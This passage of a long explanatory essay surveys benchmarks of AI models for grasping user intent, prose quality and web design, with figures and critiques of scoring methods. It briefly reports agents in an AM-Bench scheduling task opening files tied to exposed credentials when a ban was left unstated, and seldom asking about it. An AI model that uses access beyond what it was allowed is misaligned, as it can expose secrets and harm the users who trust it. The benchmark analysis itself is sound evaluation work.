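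A second model monitors the agent. If it detects a decision the user needs to make, it pauses the agent, sends the user one question and passes on the answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the second model, Claude Opus 4.8's average score on the single-agent tasks rose from 59.0 to 83.1 out of 100. Sol sent an average of 0.7 questions per task, so the gain was about 34 points per question. The other agents tested on these tasks gained between 4.9 and 24.7 points.

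These gains show that a well-timed answer can help a great deal, but they probably overstate its value in ordinary work, because Chen and Chen chose tasks in which one answer could make a big difference, and the agents working alone had no user to ask. The comparison between go-betweens is better evidence about understanding. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the go-between, with the same agent and tasks, the score reached only 70.4. With 20 tasks, some of that gap may be chance, but it suggests that noticing when a choice belongs to the user is a separate skill.

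### Research questions with details left out

The benchmarks above involve tasks with fairly definite results. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to long research reports. The study first collected real examples from three junior researchers, who rewrote their questions to an AI research agent until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 final questions, 45% added a limit on scope, such as a place or period, 37% added a technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer.

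They then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. Another model gave each agent's answer a score for how well it met the needs behind the original question. On one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA, scores fell by more than half when all three kinds of detail were gone:

| Research agent | Complete question | Vaguest version | Asked for clarification on the vaguest version |
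|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0% | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 33.4% | 1.2% |

The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, on the benchmarks where this could be measured. A user who checked the sources would find nothing wrong, even if the report answered a question she hadn't meant to ask.

Asking for clarification could also lower an agent's score, because the test ended at that point, before the agent had written a report. Even if GPT-5.4 scored zero on every task where it asked a question, that would explain only about 11 of the 39.5 points it lost, assuming those tasks were typical.

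Agents more often stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four kinds of vague question, these answers lost more points than answers in which the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may be more likely to notice serious gaps. Stating an assumption also lets the user see immediately if it is wrong, a benefit the score doesn't measure.

### When several readings are reasonable

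A hidden request gives the scorer a definite answer to check against, but sometimes the model can't reasonably infer what the request is. One of AM-Bench's tasks is to count the lines in a file, and the vague version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. A word count or a short description of the contents would be a reasonable response, but only the number of lines is scored as correct.

The research questions have the same problem. One asks how temperature affects the nets that a particular species of fungus uses to trap worms, and the rewrite replaces the species with "a fungus". DR Tulu gave a broader answer, and its score fell from 75% to 25%, though nobody could have identified the species from the rewritten question. In another case, the rewrite replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", and the score rose from 59% to 84%. The lost points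 therefore measure how far the answer is from the original question, which isn't always the same as how badly the model misunderstood the user.

Unstated constraints are even harder to score fairly. In an AM-Bench scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open certain protected files, and the tool for one of them carries a warning that it exposes credentials. The missing-constraint version removes both the ban and the warning. It also adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and a tool offers "the complete validation packet for this task". An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests, but it fails for breaking a ban it was never shown. The instructions for building the benchmark allow this kind of invitation in any missing-constraint version, so the 95% failure rate on compliance is not good evidence that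 models misunderstand what users want.

Completion has a milder version of the same fault, because it can fail a model for differences that few users would care about. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one access-log report that passed every check on the report itself, but the model still failed because it had skipped a step that lists the available tools and had called a different dashboard.

A model should sometimes lose marks for breaking an unstated rule. The programmer didn't tell the agent not to delete a colleague's commits or publish a password, and she shouldn't have to. A competent assistant would infer both rules, and would ask if it found a password in the code and couldn't tell whether it was real. In AM-Bench's vague-constraint version of the scheduling task, the request still forbids opening anything clearly secret. A careful assistant might first ask what was in the packet, but models asked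 anything in only 5.8% of runs across all the vague-constraint tasks.

As in OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks, a model should be judged against what a competent person would infer from the same incomplete request, though here asking about the rule should also count as correct. AM-Bench doesn't include this comparison, but an evaluator could make it by giving the incomplete versions to several experienced people. If nearly all of them keep the rule or ask about it, a model that breaks it has made a real mistake. If most of them also open the packet, the task's author should drop the task or change the rule.

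Xu and colleagues partly address this problem. They checked whether an agent could infer each hidden fact from the remaining material, and experts removed gaps that real users would be unlikely to leave. Only 232 of 792 candidate versions remained, including the complete ones. A scorer could also accept any of several reasonable results, or give the agent full marks for asking about the right gap.

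With these checks, a hidden request can be used to score part of how well an assistant understands intent. The score is sound when competent people agree on what the user meant, or agree that the assistant should ask. When they would read the request differently and see no need to ask, the score mostly measures whether the assistant chose the author's reading.

### Personal habits and changing wishes

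None of these benchmarks tests whether a model has learned one person's habits. After a few months of working with a programmer, a human colleague would know that she likes short pull request descriptions and wants to see test changes separately. A fair test would need a long record of her earlier requests and reactions, and she would have to judge the results herself, because other programmers have different habits.

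The hidden-request method also assumes that the user's wish was complete before the work began. The simulated user in JarvisBench has a fixed profile, so a model can discover its preferences during a task, but they can't change. Real users may decide what they want in response to what the model produces. The researchers whom Wen and colleagues studied rewrote their questions after reading an answer, so some details that seem to be missing from their first questions may be things they didn't yet want.

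The programmer, too, might look at the tidied branch and decide it should be two pull requests after all. To test how well an agent handles this, an evaluator would have to let the user change her mind partway through and score the agent against what she wanted at the end. That would require real or realistically simulated users, and the score would also depend on how well the agent responds to corrections.

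## The quality of prose

A benchmark can score some parts of prose quality much better than others. Suppose a user asks a model for a letter of condolence to a neighbour whose wife has died, and the letter must be under 150 words and mention her garden. A program can count the words and search for the word "garden", but a reader has to judge whether the letter sounds kind, and two readers may disagree about whether it is well written.

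The table applies the three questions from the first section: whether competent people agree, whether an affordable scorer can track their judgement, and whether the score still tracks it after models are trained to raise that score.

| Part of prose quality | In the letter | Which question gets a no |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and stated constraints | Correct spelling, under 150 words | None |
| Clarity | The neighbour can tell what help the writer is offering | Training, at least in fiction, where a model can explain too much |
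| Accuracy of tone | Warm, and neither jokey nor grand | Training, because a model can exaggerate a tone to make it obvious |
| Absence of stock phrases | No "words cannot express" | Training, because a model can swap listed phrases for new ones |
| Originality | A memory of the garden that nobody else would have chosen | Agreement and scorer for a single text, though sameness across many texts is easier to score |
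| Literary merit | The neighbour keeps the letter for its writing | Agreement among general readers, and an affordable scorer among trained ones |

The verdicts on training are mostly predictions, since few researchers have trained a model on these scores and then asked readers about the result.

### Grammar, constraints and clarity

Language models have little left to gain on the parts of prose that are easiest to check. For *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three readers mark 24 essays by language models and six by Korean students, using a rubric with 16 criteria. All 72 ratings of the models' essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for register (how well the level of formality suits the essay). Overall, the models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher than the students' on a 100-point scale.

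The students had the highest or joint highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, though the readers agreed only weakly on these criteria. A rubric total can therefore obscure a model's weakness, because it includes points for spelling that every model gets. The study included only six student essays, so it is poor evidence about students in general.

Clarity is harder to check, but rules can test some aspects of it. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, a 2026 paper about a model built for fiction, uses a language model to extract facts from a story and a fixed rule to judge them. For example, the language model could list whose thoughts each paragraph reports, and the rule could fail any scene that switches from one character's thoughts to another's. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the specialised model on three of these tests, including those for a clear opening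 situation and a consistent viewpoint.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) suggests that general assistants do well here because their developers train them to be clear. Fiction often needs to be unclear, for example by leaving a question open for several chapters. A model trained to maximise clarity might therefore write good instruction manuals but dull thrillers.

### Tone as a guessing game

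Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressivityBench*, found a neat way to make tone checkable. They ask a model to write, say, a line of dialogue that sounds apologetic without using the word. A second model, which doesn't know the target, then guesses the tone from a list of four: cautionary, witty, apathetic or apologetic. After many rounds, they calculate

score = information the guesses give about the intended tone ÷ information needed to identify it

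The score is 0 if the guesses about tone are no better than chance and 1 if they are always right. Errors lower the score sharply. With two equally common labels, a guesser who is right 79% of the time scores only about 0.26.

To choose the tasks, Tint and colleagues had university students guess labels for texts that people had written. The students scored 0.97 on tone, 0.26 on whether a text message was formal or casual, and 0.03 on the speaker's profession, a task the researchers then dropped. The tone score overstates how well readers can tell tones apart, because the researchers had picked the four most distinct tones from more than 20. Readers would probably find it harder to tell "warm" from "affectionate". GPT-4o gave the students' most common answer 92% of the time, so the researchers used it to guess the labels in the benchmark.

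This method tests whether a tone comes across, but not whether it suits the occasion. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI, gives an example from its writing benchmark. A parent wanted a casual thank-you note to go with coffee for the staff of a child's school. One model wrote a note wishing that the steam would fog their glasses the way their compassion had blurred the family's fears. Readers could easily guess that the tone was grateful, but a professional writer found it awkward for a cup of coffee. Training a model to make its tone easy to guess would probably encourage this sort of excess.

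### What counters of bad habits miss

Programs can count many of the habits that writing teachers warn against. Novelcrafter, which makes software for novelists, has a set of tests called *NC Bench*. One of them, *Bad Writing Habits*, checks for problems including clichés, purple prose, weak dialogue tags, the passive voice, and words and names typical of AI.

NC Bench's *Past progressive (was/were + -ing) overuse* counter penalises phrases like "she was walking" where "she walked" would do. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small and old model, ranks first of 80 entries with 100%, though few people would choose it to write a story over Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks 65th with 88.3%, or Gemini 3 Pro, which ranks 74th with 76.5%.

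This is partly because the ranking isn't based only on prose. GPT-5.2 also scored 100% but ranks 17th, behind a model that scored 98.7%. The page lists cost, speed and stability next to each score, and the ranking probably combines them, which would favour a small model. But GPT-4.1 Mini still ties with GPT-5.2 on score alone.

The larger problem is that the counter counts the past progressive even where it is correct. "She was crossing the road when the car hit her" needs it, because "she crossed the road when the car hit her" suggests that she crossed after being hit. A story made up of sentences like "He sat. He ate. He left." would get full marks despite being monotonous.

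A model's rank also depends on which habit is counted. One version of GPT-4o is fourth on the past progressive but 78th in NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency*, where it scores 2.9%. Claude 3.5 Haiku is 70th on the past progressive and first in NC Bench's *Sentence opener variety*. A writer who hates one habit could use these lists to choose a model, but none of them ranks models by how well they write.

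People don't fully agree on what to count, either. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, interviewed experts about what makes text seem like "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI writing. They found that yes-or-no judgments of whether a text was slop were somewhat subjective. Context matters too, since most people would want a stock phrase like "I'm so sorry for your loss" in a letter of condolence.

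### Stories marked by model judges

Another approach is to give every model the same story elements and have model judges grade the results. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark in which each model writes 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. A prompt might call for a retired diver, a cracked teapot and a wish to be forgiven. Seven model judges answer 16 questions about each story, some on how well it uses the elements and others on plot, atmosphere or originality.

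Judges can reliably check whether a story includes a required element, such as a teapot, but the quality of the story's atmosphere is a matter of opinion. One story-writing benchmark originally averaged both kinds of judgment into a grade from 0 to 10. Later versions dropped these grades, and judges now compare two stories written from the same elements. A formula turns their choices into ratings with an average of zero.

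Such ratings depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose models A, B and C have ratings of +1, 0 and −1, and a new model, D, is as far above A as A is above B. After D joins, the four ratings become +1.5 (D), +0.5 (A), −0.5 (B) and −1.5 (C). A's rating has halved, although its stories are the same.

Epoch AI kept only the old 0 to 10 grades, frozen in August 2025, for its index of model capabilities. An evaluator could make pairwise ratings comparable over time by keeping some old stories in the pool and fixing their ratings. The Remote Labor Index does something similar by setting the rating of human professionals at 1,000.

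EQ-Bench, which began as a test of emotional intelligence, has two tests of this kind, Creative Writing v3 and Longform Writing. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers the first test's 32 prompts three times, and the scoring combines a rubric with pairwise ratings. Surge AI says the judge is based on Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025.

Surge AI found that this judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than a coin flip. That seems to be the lowest of several figures, and Surge AI has a commercial reason to prefer human judges. But its main example is persuasive. A user asked for a story about moving from school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model used four metaphors in the first five sentences and continued the story well past the move to college, until the character had a law degree and an ex-wife.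 The human judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, while the model judge strongly preferred the first one, even for coherence and avoiding clichés.

The model judge did mark the overwritten story down for "poetic overload" and verbosity, the faults that bothered the human judges, but these were only two of nine criteria. Giving them more weight might have corrected this verdict, though it could also penalise stories that use metaphor well.

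Model judges can be even less reliable when they compare human writing with model writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first. A model judge gave the human drafts a rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. By the usual formula, that gap means odds of about 280,000 to 1 against a human draft winning a comparison. The same judge was moderately good at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers, and its scores on that measure had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'.

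A judge trained on professional edits may do better. An edited paragraph is presumably better than the original, so each edit provides a labelled pair. A judge trained this way reached 74% accuracy on the benchmark in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), well above earlier methods, and a check with nine professional writers supported the result. The models it helped still wrote prose far below expert quality.

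### What trained readers prefer

Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and his colleagues ran the most informative experiments on literary merit. In 2024, professional writers found that AI stories passed a third to a tenth as many tests of creativity as stories by successful authors, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). Chakrabarty later studied whether that result depends on how people use the model.

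Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both the writers and the models used the same prompt, which had 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen.

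The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works except for the passage that everyone had to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The readers chose the better-written excerpt in some comparisons and the one closer to the original author's style in others.

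| Question and type of model | Experts who chose AI | General readers who chose AI | Agreement among experts | Agreement among general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted models are conversions from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. The agreement figures are kappas:

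kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people choosing between two options agree by chance at least 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.41 therefore means two experts chose the same excerpt at least 70% of the time, about as often as the experts in GDPval agreed. A kappa of 0.67 means they agreed at least 83% of the time. The general readers, whose kappa was 0.08, agreed only about 55% of the time.

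*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, uses 131 general readers and decides each pair by majority vote. Most of the three experts judging each pair preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs. After fine-tuning, most preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of pairs. General readers preferred the AI excerpts both before and after fine-tuning.

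The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and whether a text was easy to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how images and sentence structure served the meaning. So the groups may have disagreed partly because they were judging different aspects of the prose.

These results matter for any writing benchmark scored by people, because the choice of scorers can reverse the ranking. Given the same excerpts, a panel of general readers would have ranked the prompted models above trained writers, and a panel of experts would have ranked them well below. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. A vote that large measures very precisely what most readers prefer, but it doesn't show what an editor would think.

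The change after fine-tuning suggests that much of what the experts disliked came from model habits that training could remove. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that the detector scored as more likely to be AI-written. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of that link, and three measures of style together accounted for about 25%. Counting clichés therefore captures only a small part of what experts dislike.

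These models are all old now, and the excerpts are too short to test plot or character. The writers were also imitating somebody else, which may not be what they do best. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) used longer texts, with keen readers comparing human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. When reading closely, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgements (68%). When reading ordinarily, they preferred it in 19 of 30 (63%), which is too few judgements to rule out chance. The AI's quality also varied more within a book than the human translator's did, which readers couldn't see from a 450-word excerpt.

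Hiding a text's source from raters is sensible, but it may matter less than researchers expect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories that were labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. With roughly 85 readers per group, the experiment could have missed a modest bias. It also doesn't show how professional writers would react to the labels.

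### Ten good stories with one plot

Originality is hard to score in a single text. A common measure counts how many of the text's n-grams (runs of a few words) are missing from a large collection of existing writing. A nonsense sentence such as "The refrigerator forgave Tuesday" would score very well. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with 8,618 judgements by expert writers. Expressions that scored as more novel were more likely to seem creative to the experts, but about 91% of those in the top quarter for novelty did not. Model judges' ratings of novelty matched expert preferences better than the n-gram measure did.

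The essayist Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that any method that scores texts one at a time will miss a more important failure, which is that a model's texts are too similar to each other. Suppose a judge reads ten stories by model A. In each one, a lonely clockmaker finds a letter from his estranged brother, repairs one last clock and forgives him. The names, towns and sentences differ, and every story is moving, so each gets 9 out of 10. Model B's ten stories have ten different plots and average 8.5. Model A wins the benchmark, although anyone who read all twenty stories would quickly get bored with model A's.

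Pairwise comparison doesn't help, because each vote sets one clockmaker story against one of B's. The evaluator has to compare A's stories with each other:

diversity = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of stories by the same model

A model's diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its stories. Ten stories make 45 pairs. If the average similarity is 0.9 for model A and 0.3 for model B, their diversity scores are 0.1 and 0.7. A program can estimate similarity by turning each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Reducing each story to its themes, events and outcome first helps, because otherwise a model could look diverse just by changing a character's name.

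A model that wrote nonsense would also score well on diversity, so an evaluator should count only stories above a minimum quality. Gwern suggests doing the same for estimation puzzles by throwing out wildly wrong answers and then measuring how much the rest differ.

Gwern was writing about models from 2024 and couldn't think of a benchmark that did this. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) have since come close in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with popular human stories for each, and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, write stories from the same prompts.

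A judge compares two stories with a reference story and decides which has the more similar narrative. Two people who judged the same 100 sets of stories agreed 86% of the time, which is high for a question about fiction. An automatic method based on embeddings agreed with them 82% of the time, so the researchers used it for the full comparison.

When the reference story and one of the two candidates came from the same model, the judge picked that candidate between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the larger models. The judge would have picked it about half the time if a model's stories were no more alike than anyone else's. When people wrote both the reference and one candidate, the judge picked that candidate 30.8% of the time, so a human story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's.

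The comparison is slightly unfair because the human stories come from many authors, while each model's stories come from a single source. One person writing two stories from the same prompt might also repeat herself. But different models' stories also resembled each other. When the reference came from a model and one candidate was human, the judge chose the human story at most 16.8% of the time. Asking the models for something different and making their word choices more random did little to reduce the similarity.

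In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) show how specific the repetition can be. They asked four small models from different developers to write a story, with no other instructions, and collected 20,000 stories. Just over half featured a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name that appeared about 900 times as often as in recent novels. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of all the stories.

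A list of banned words would catch these stories now that the pattern is known, but a model trained to avoid lighthouses might overuse windmills instead. Models also repeat narrative choices. *StoryScope* (2026) describes stories by these choices and finds that five AI models form a tight cluster, well apart from human authors. The AI and human stories remained easy to tell apart after the researchers edited for style.

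Someone who wants one story may never notice any of this, but it becomes a problem when many people use the same model. If ten friends of the widower each ask for a condolence letter, all ten may be pleased with theirs, but he will receive ten letters saying that her roses will bloom again.

### Is taste too personal for one score?

Gwern also objects that benchmarks treat differences in taste as noise. In one set of experiments he cites, people disagreed about simple summaries up to 35% of the time, and the researchers took this as a reason to replace human judges with a model. Rewarding whatever is most popular on average may produce writing that few people either dislike or love.

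The general readers' choices in Chakrabarty's experiment support this objection. The readers preferred prompted AI text 57% of the time, and with 516 readers that average is quite precise. But any two readers agreed only about 55% of the time, so the average is almost useless for predicting what a particular reader will like.

The trained readers' judgments are evidence on the other side. Their agreement was well above chance, and not only because they shared a dislike of AI writing. After fine-tuning had removed most of the obvious signs of AI, they chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, so they didn't consistently favor either human or AI writing. Yet their agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so they must have been responding to something in the individual excerpts.

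However, the experts had similar backgrounds. All 28 were between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, and most were students or graduates of a few selective programmes. Their agreement may partly reflect what those programmes teach. Critics from another country, or editors of romance novels, might agree just as closely with each other but prefer different excerpts. An expert panel can therefore support a score for literary merit only as that panel judges it.

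When general readers disagree, asking them to rate the same excerpts again would show whether the cause is taste or carelessness. If their tastes proved stable, a benchmark could test whether a model can learn them. The model would see twenty of a reader's past choices and predict the next ten, and its score would be the improvement over always guessing the most popular excerpt. If readers often changed their minds, such a benchmark would have little personal taste to measure.

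## The quality of visual and interface design

Web pages are easier to benchmark than stories in one way, because a program can open a page and use it. Suppose a hearing clinic asks a model for a home page with its opening hours, its prices and a booking form. A program can check that the page loads, that the prices appear and that the form sends a booking. It can't easily check whether the page looks right for a hearing clinic, or whether an 80-year-old patient could book an appointment.

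### What a program can check

*HTMLCure* (2026) introduced HTMLBench, a set of 400 requests for web pages. Its tests click, type and resize the window, then check what changes. According to *WebWorld* (2026), HTMLBench has 6,000 of these tests, and each page gets a score out of 100 for rendering, functionality, interactivity, code quality and visual design. Only visual design needs a model judge. The browser measurements in *RefCraft* (2026) also cover whether a page handles unusual content and whether its controls change anything, since a model can easily draw a button that does nothing.

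Some rules of good design are formulas. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, define the contrast between text and its background as

contrast = (lighter luminance + 0.05) ÷ (darker luminance + 0.05)

where luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 21, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5. But a page could pass this test with the clinic's phone number in small type at the very bottom, where few patients would look. Designers call the ordering of a page by importance its visual hierarchy, and judging it requires some idea of what visitors came for.

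Suppose two models produce pages that pass every automatic check. Page A has a purple gradient, the slogan "Hear the difference" and three matching cards with emojis. With different text, the same design could be used for accounting software. Page B has large type, a photo of the clinic's front door and a short description of what happens during a hearing test. Page B suits the clinic better, so a good design scorer should give it the higher score.

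### Copying a finished design

Some benchmarks avoid questions of taste by giving the model a design to copy. In *Design2Code* (2024), a model sees a screenshot of a real web page and writes code to reproduce it. The benchmark has 484 pages, plus a separate set of 80 hard ones. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator can check success by rendering the generated code. Programs can then measure how similar the two images and their text are.

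This method would easily separate the two pages, but it would give the higher score to whichever one the clinic supplied a picture of. The person who drew the reference has already made the design decisions, so the score measures how well the model carries them out. That skill is still useful. Alderson gave Gemini 3 Pro screenshots and style files from an existing product, and got prototypes that matched its branding, at least to his "non-professional-designer eyes".

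### Model judges that look at pages and use them

Other benchmarks let the model choose the design, and a judge model scores the result. In *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge gets the code, three screenshots (taken before, during and after a scripted interaction) and a ten-item checklist for the task. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has an agent explore the page while recording video.

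One Cookie-Bench request was for a Super Mario game. The judge first gave a model's game 8.0 for functionality because the code looked complete. When the agent played it, Mario couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap, and the judge lowered the score to 7.0. The agent found a fault that a screenshot wouldn't have shown, but one point seems a small penalty for it.

Two newer benchmarks compare their judges with professional designers. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has agents design complete apps in Figma, a program for drawing interfaces. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of web pages from 44 designers and tested whether models could predict them.

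| Benchmark | Size | What the judge sees | Leading model | Human comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactsBench | 1,825 tasks | Code and three screenshots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Front-end engineers | Up to 90.95% of pairs |
| Cookie-Bench | 1,000 requests | Screenshots and video of the page in use | Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert raters | 61.6% of pairs |
| FigmaEval | 84 tasks, 783 screens | Screenshots and a summary of the file's layers | Claude Opus 5.5 | Professional designers | 76.6% of pairs |
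| AUV-Bench | 1,395 web pages | One screenshot | Kimi K3 | Professional designers | Correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 for leading models |

These agreement figures aren't directly comparable. Cookie-Bench's figure comes from four models with similar scores, so many of the pairs were probably close, and a tie counted as agreement only if the judge and the raters both chose a tie. ArtifactsBench used engineers as raters, and they may care about different things than designers. Its main judge was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that ranked first. A second judge from another company produced a similar ranking, but the two rankings differed mostly among the top models, where a bias towards Gemini would matter most.

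A judge's agreement with people can also be poor evidence that it is using a design's appearance. A version of Yang and colleagues' judge that read only the code agreed with people about aesthetics 52.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the full version with screenshots and video.

FigmaEval gives each agent the app's content, brand colours, typefaces and images, but not the original layout. Three judge models mark the result against 22 criteria, such as whether related information is grouped together and whether empty space has a purpose. The judges' agreement with designers was 76.6% with these criteria, but 65.6% when they gave a single overall score instead. Detailed criteria therefore helped in FigmaEval, although rubrics worked badly for the Remote Labor Index.

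The judges and designers agreed even more closely on the ranking of models. They put 48 of the 55 possible pairs of models in FigmaEval in the same order. The other seven pairs all came from a group of five models whose win rates with designers were within three points of each other.

Judges seem better at comparing pages than at scoring them. Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged pages, for example by spoiling the spacing or typography, and had two models score them. Qwen3.8-Max gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original in 86.4% of cases. But when shown both versions together, it identified the damaged one about 80% of the time.

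A model can win most of its comparisons without producing good designs if its rivals' designs are worse. In AUV-Bench, Kimi K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons against a pool that included several small models that did very badly, but its pages averaged only 3.18 out of 5 on a scale adjusted to match designers' ratings. In a second test against six other leading models, all using the same coding harness, its win rate was 65.9%, while its quality score barely changed, at 3.13.

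### Public votes between two pages

Arena also has a contest for web pages, which uses anonymous voting like its chatbot rankings. On 19 June, Arena (2026) listed 391,241 votes on 90 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 1,654 points. Design Arena, a separate site, runs similar contests in randomised tournaments. DesignArena's *Methodology* describes a model's rating as preliminary until the model has enough comparisons, typically 200. Even with 200 votes against evenly matched opponents, the margin of error would be nearly 50 rating points either way.

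Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that a model may need any skill involved in building an appealing application that works as the user intended. A single vote therefore can't show whether a page won because it looked better or because the other page's form was broken.

The rules of the contest can also limit the design. When Arena's web contest was new, it required models to use grey boxes with dashed borders in place of images, according to instructions published by the software developer Simon Willison. Under that rule, page B would lose its photo of the clinic's door, while page A would keep its gradient and emojis.

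It is unclear how closely these votes match designers' opinions. ArtifactsBench's ranking of models was 94.4% consistent with Arena's, based on how far each model's rank differs between the two lists. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) also offers an automatic substitute for Design Arena's votes, with 840 test cases. But a model judge that predicts popular taste may not predict expert taste. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) cites earlier research in which expert taste correlated only moderately with ordinary users' taste.

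### Telling the generic page from the suited one

FigmaEval's rubric would probably score pages A and B about equally. None of its 22 criteria measures whether a design suits the product's audience. The closest criterion is overall polish, where a coherent page with an "ordinary" composition loses one point out of 53.

*VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of 211 tasks that include web pages and presentations, adjusts the meaning of each rating to the task's audience, purpose and medium. For the clinic, the highest mark for visual presentation could require type that older patients can read and a tone that reassures nervous ones. Page B would then win, but only if whoever defined the ratings had thought of these needs in advance.

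*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's designs change when the product does. Fifteen models each designed 80 pairs of pages. The two pages in each pair had the same goal, such as managing account settings, but were for different products. A model's creative range is the average difference between the two pages in each pair, calculated like the diversity score for stories.

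All fifteen models met more than 90% of the requirements in their briefs, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2%, slightly more than the human designers. But the models averaged 0.581 for creative range, while the human designers scored 0.902. Even when a single model designed pages for two unrelated tasks, the pages differed by only 0.811 on average.

The human designers had an advantage because they could adapt designs from public galleries, including one run by Kombai, the company that made the benchmark. The measure also rewards any change, whether or not it suits the product, so a model that chose a style at random might do well. A low score is more informative, because a model that gives the clinic and an accounting firm nearly the same page probably isn't fitting the design to either.

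As with repetitive stories, a vote on one page per model can't reveal this. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest creative range of the fifteen models, at 0.472, but came second in the designers' votes in FigmaEval. These results don't conflict, because the tasks were different. An anonymous reviewer who looked at several pages by each model for *Model rankings* complained of "cards, cards, cards galore" from an OpenAI model.

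### Alderson's panel of designers

Alderson proposed having designers rank screenshots, but a similar benchmark already existed. In August 2025, Jung and colleagues used ten AI website builders to make 300 sites from 30 prompts. They recruited 194 experts, about two-thirds of them designers. The experts made 4,075 blind choices between pairs of sites, answering the question "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" Orchids, one of the builders, came first and won 67.5% of its comparisons.

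UI-Bench improves on Alderson's idea by requiring experts to view the whole page, not just the top. But it ranks website builders, which add their own templates and software to the underlying models. FigmaEval is closer to what he wanted because it compares models in the same harness and has designers vote without knowing which model made each design.

Static screenshots can't show effects that appear through scrolling, hovering or animation, so *WebViSE* (2026) leaves out one benchmark's appearance score. UI-Bench deliberately excludes loading time and accessibility. It also has no human-made sites for comparison, so it can't show whether the best tool is good enough to replace a designer.

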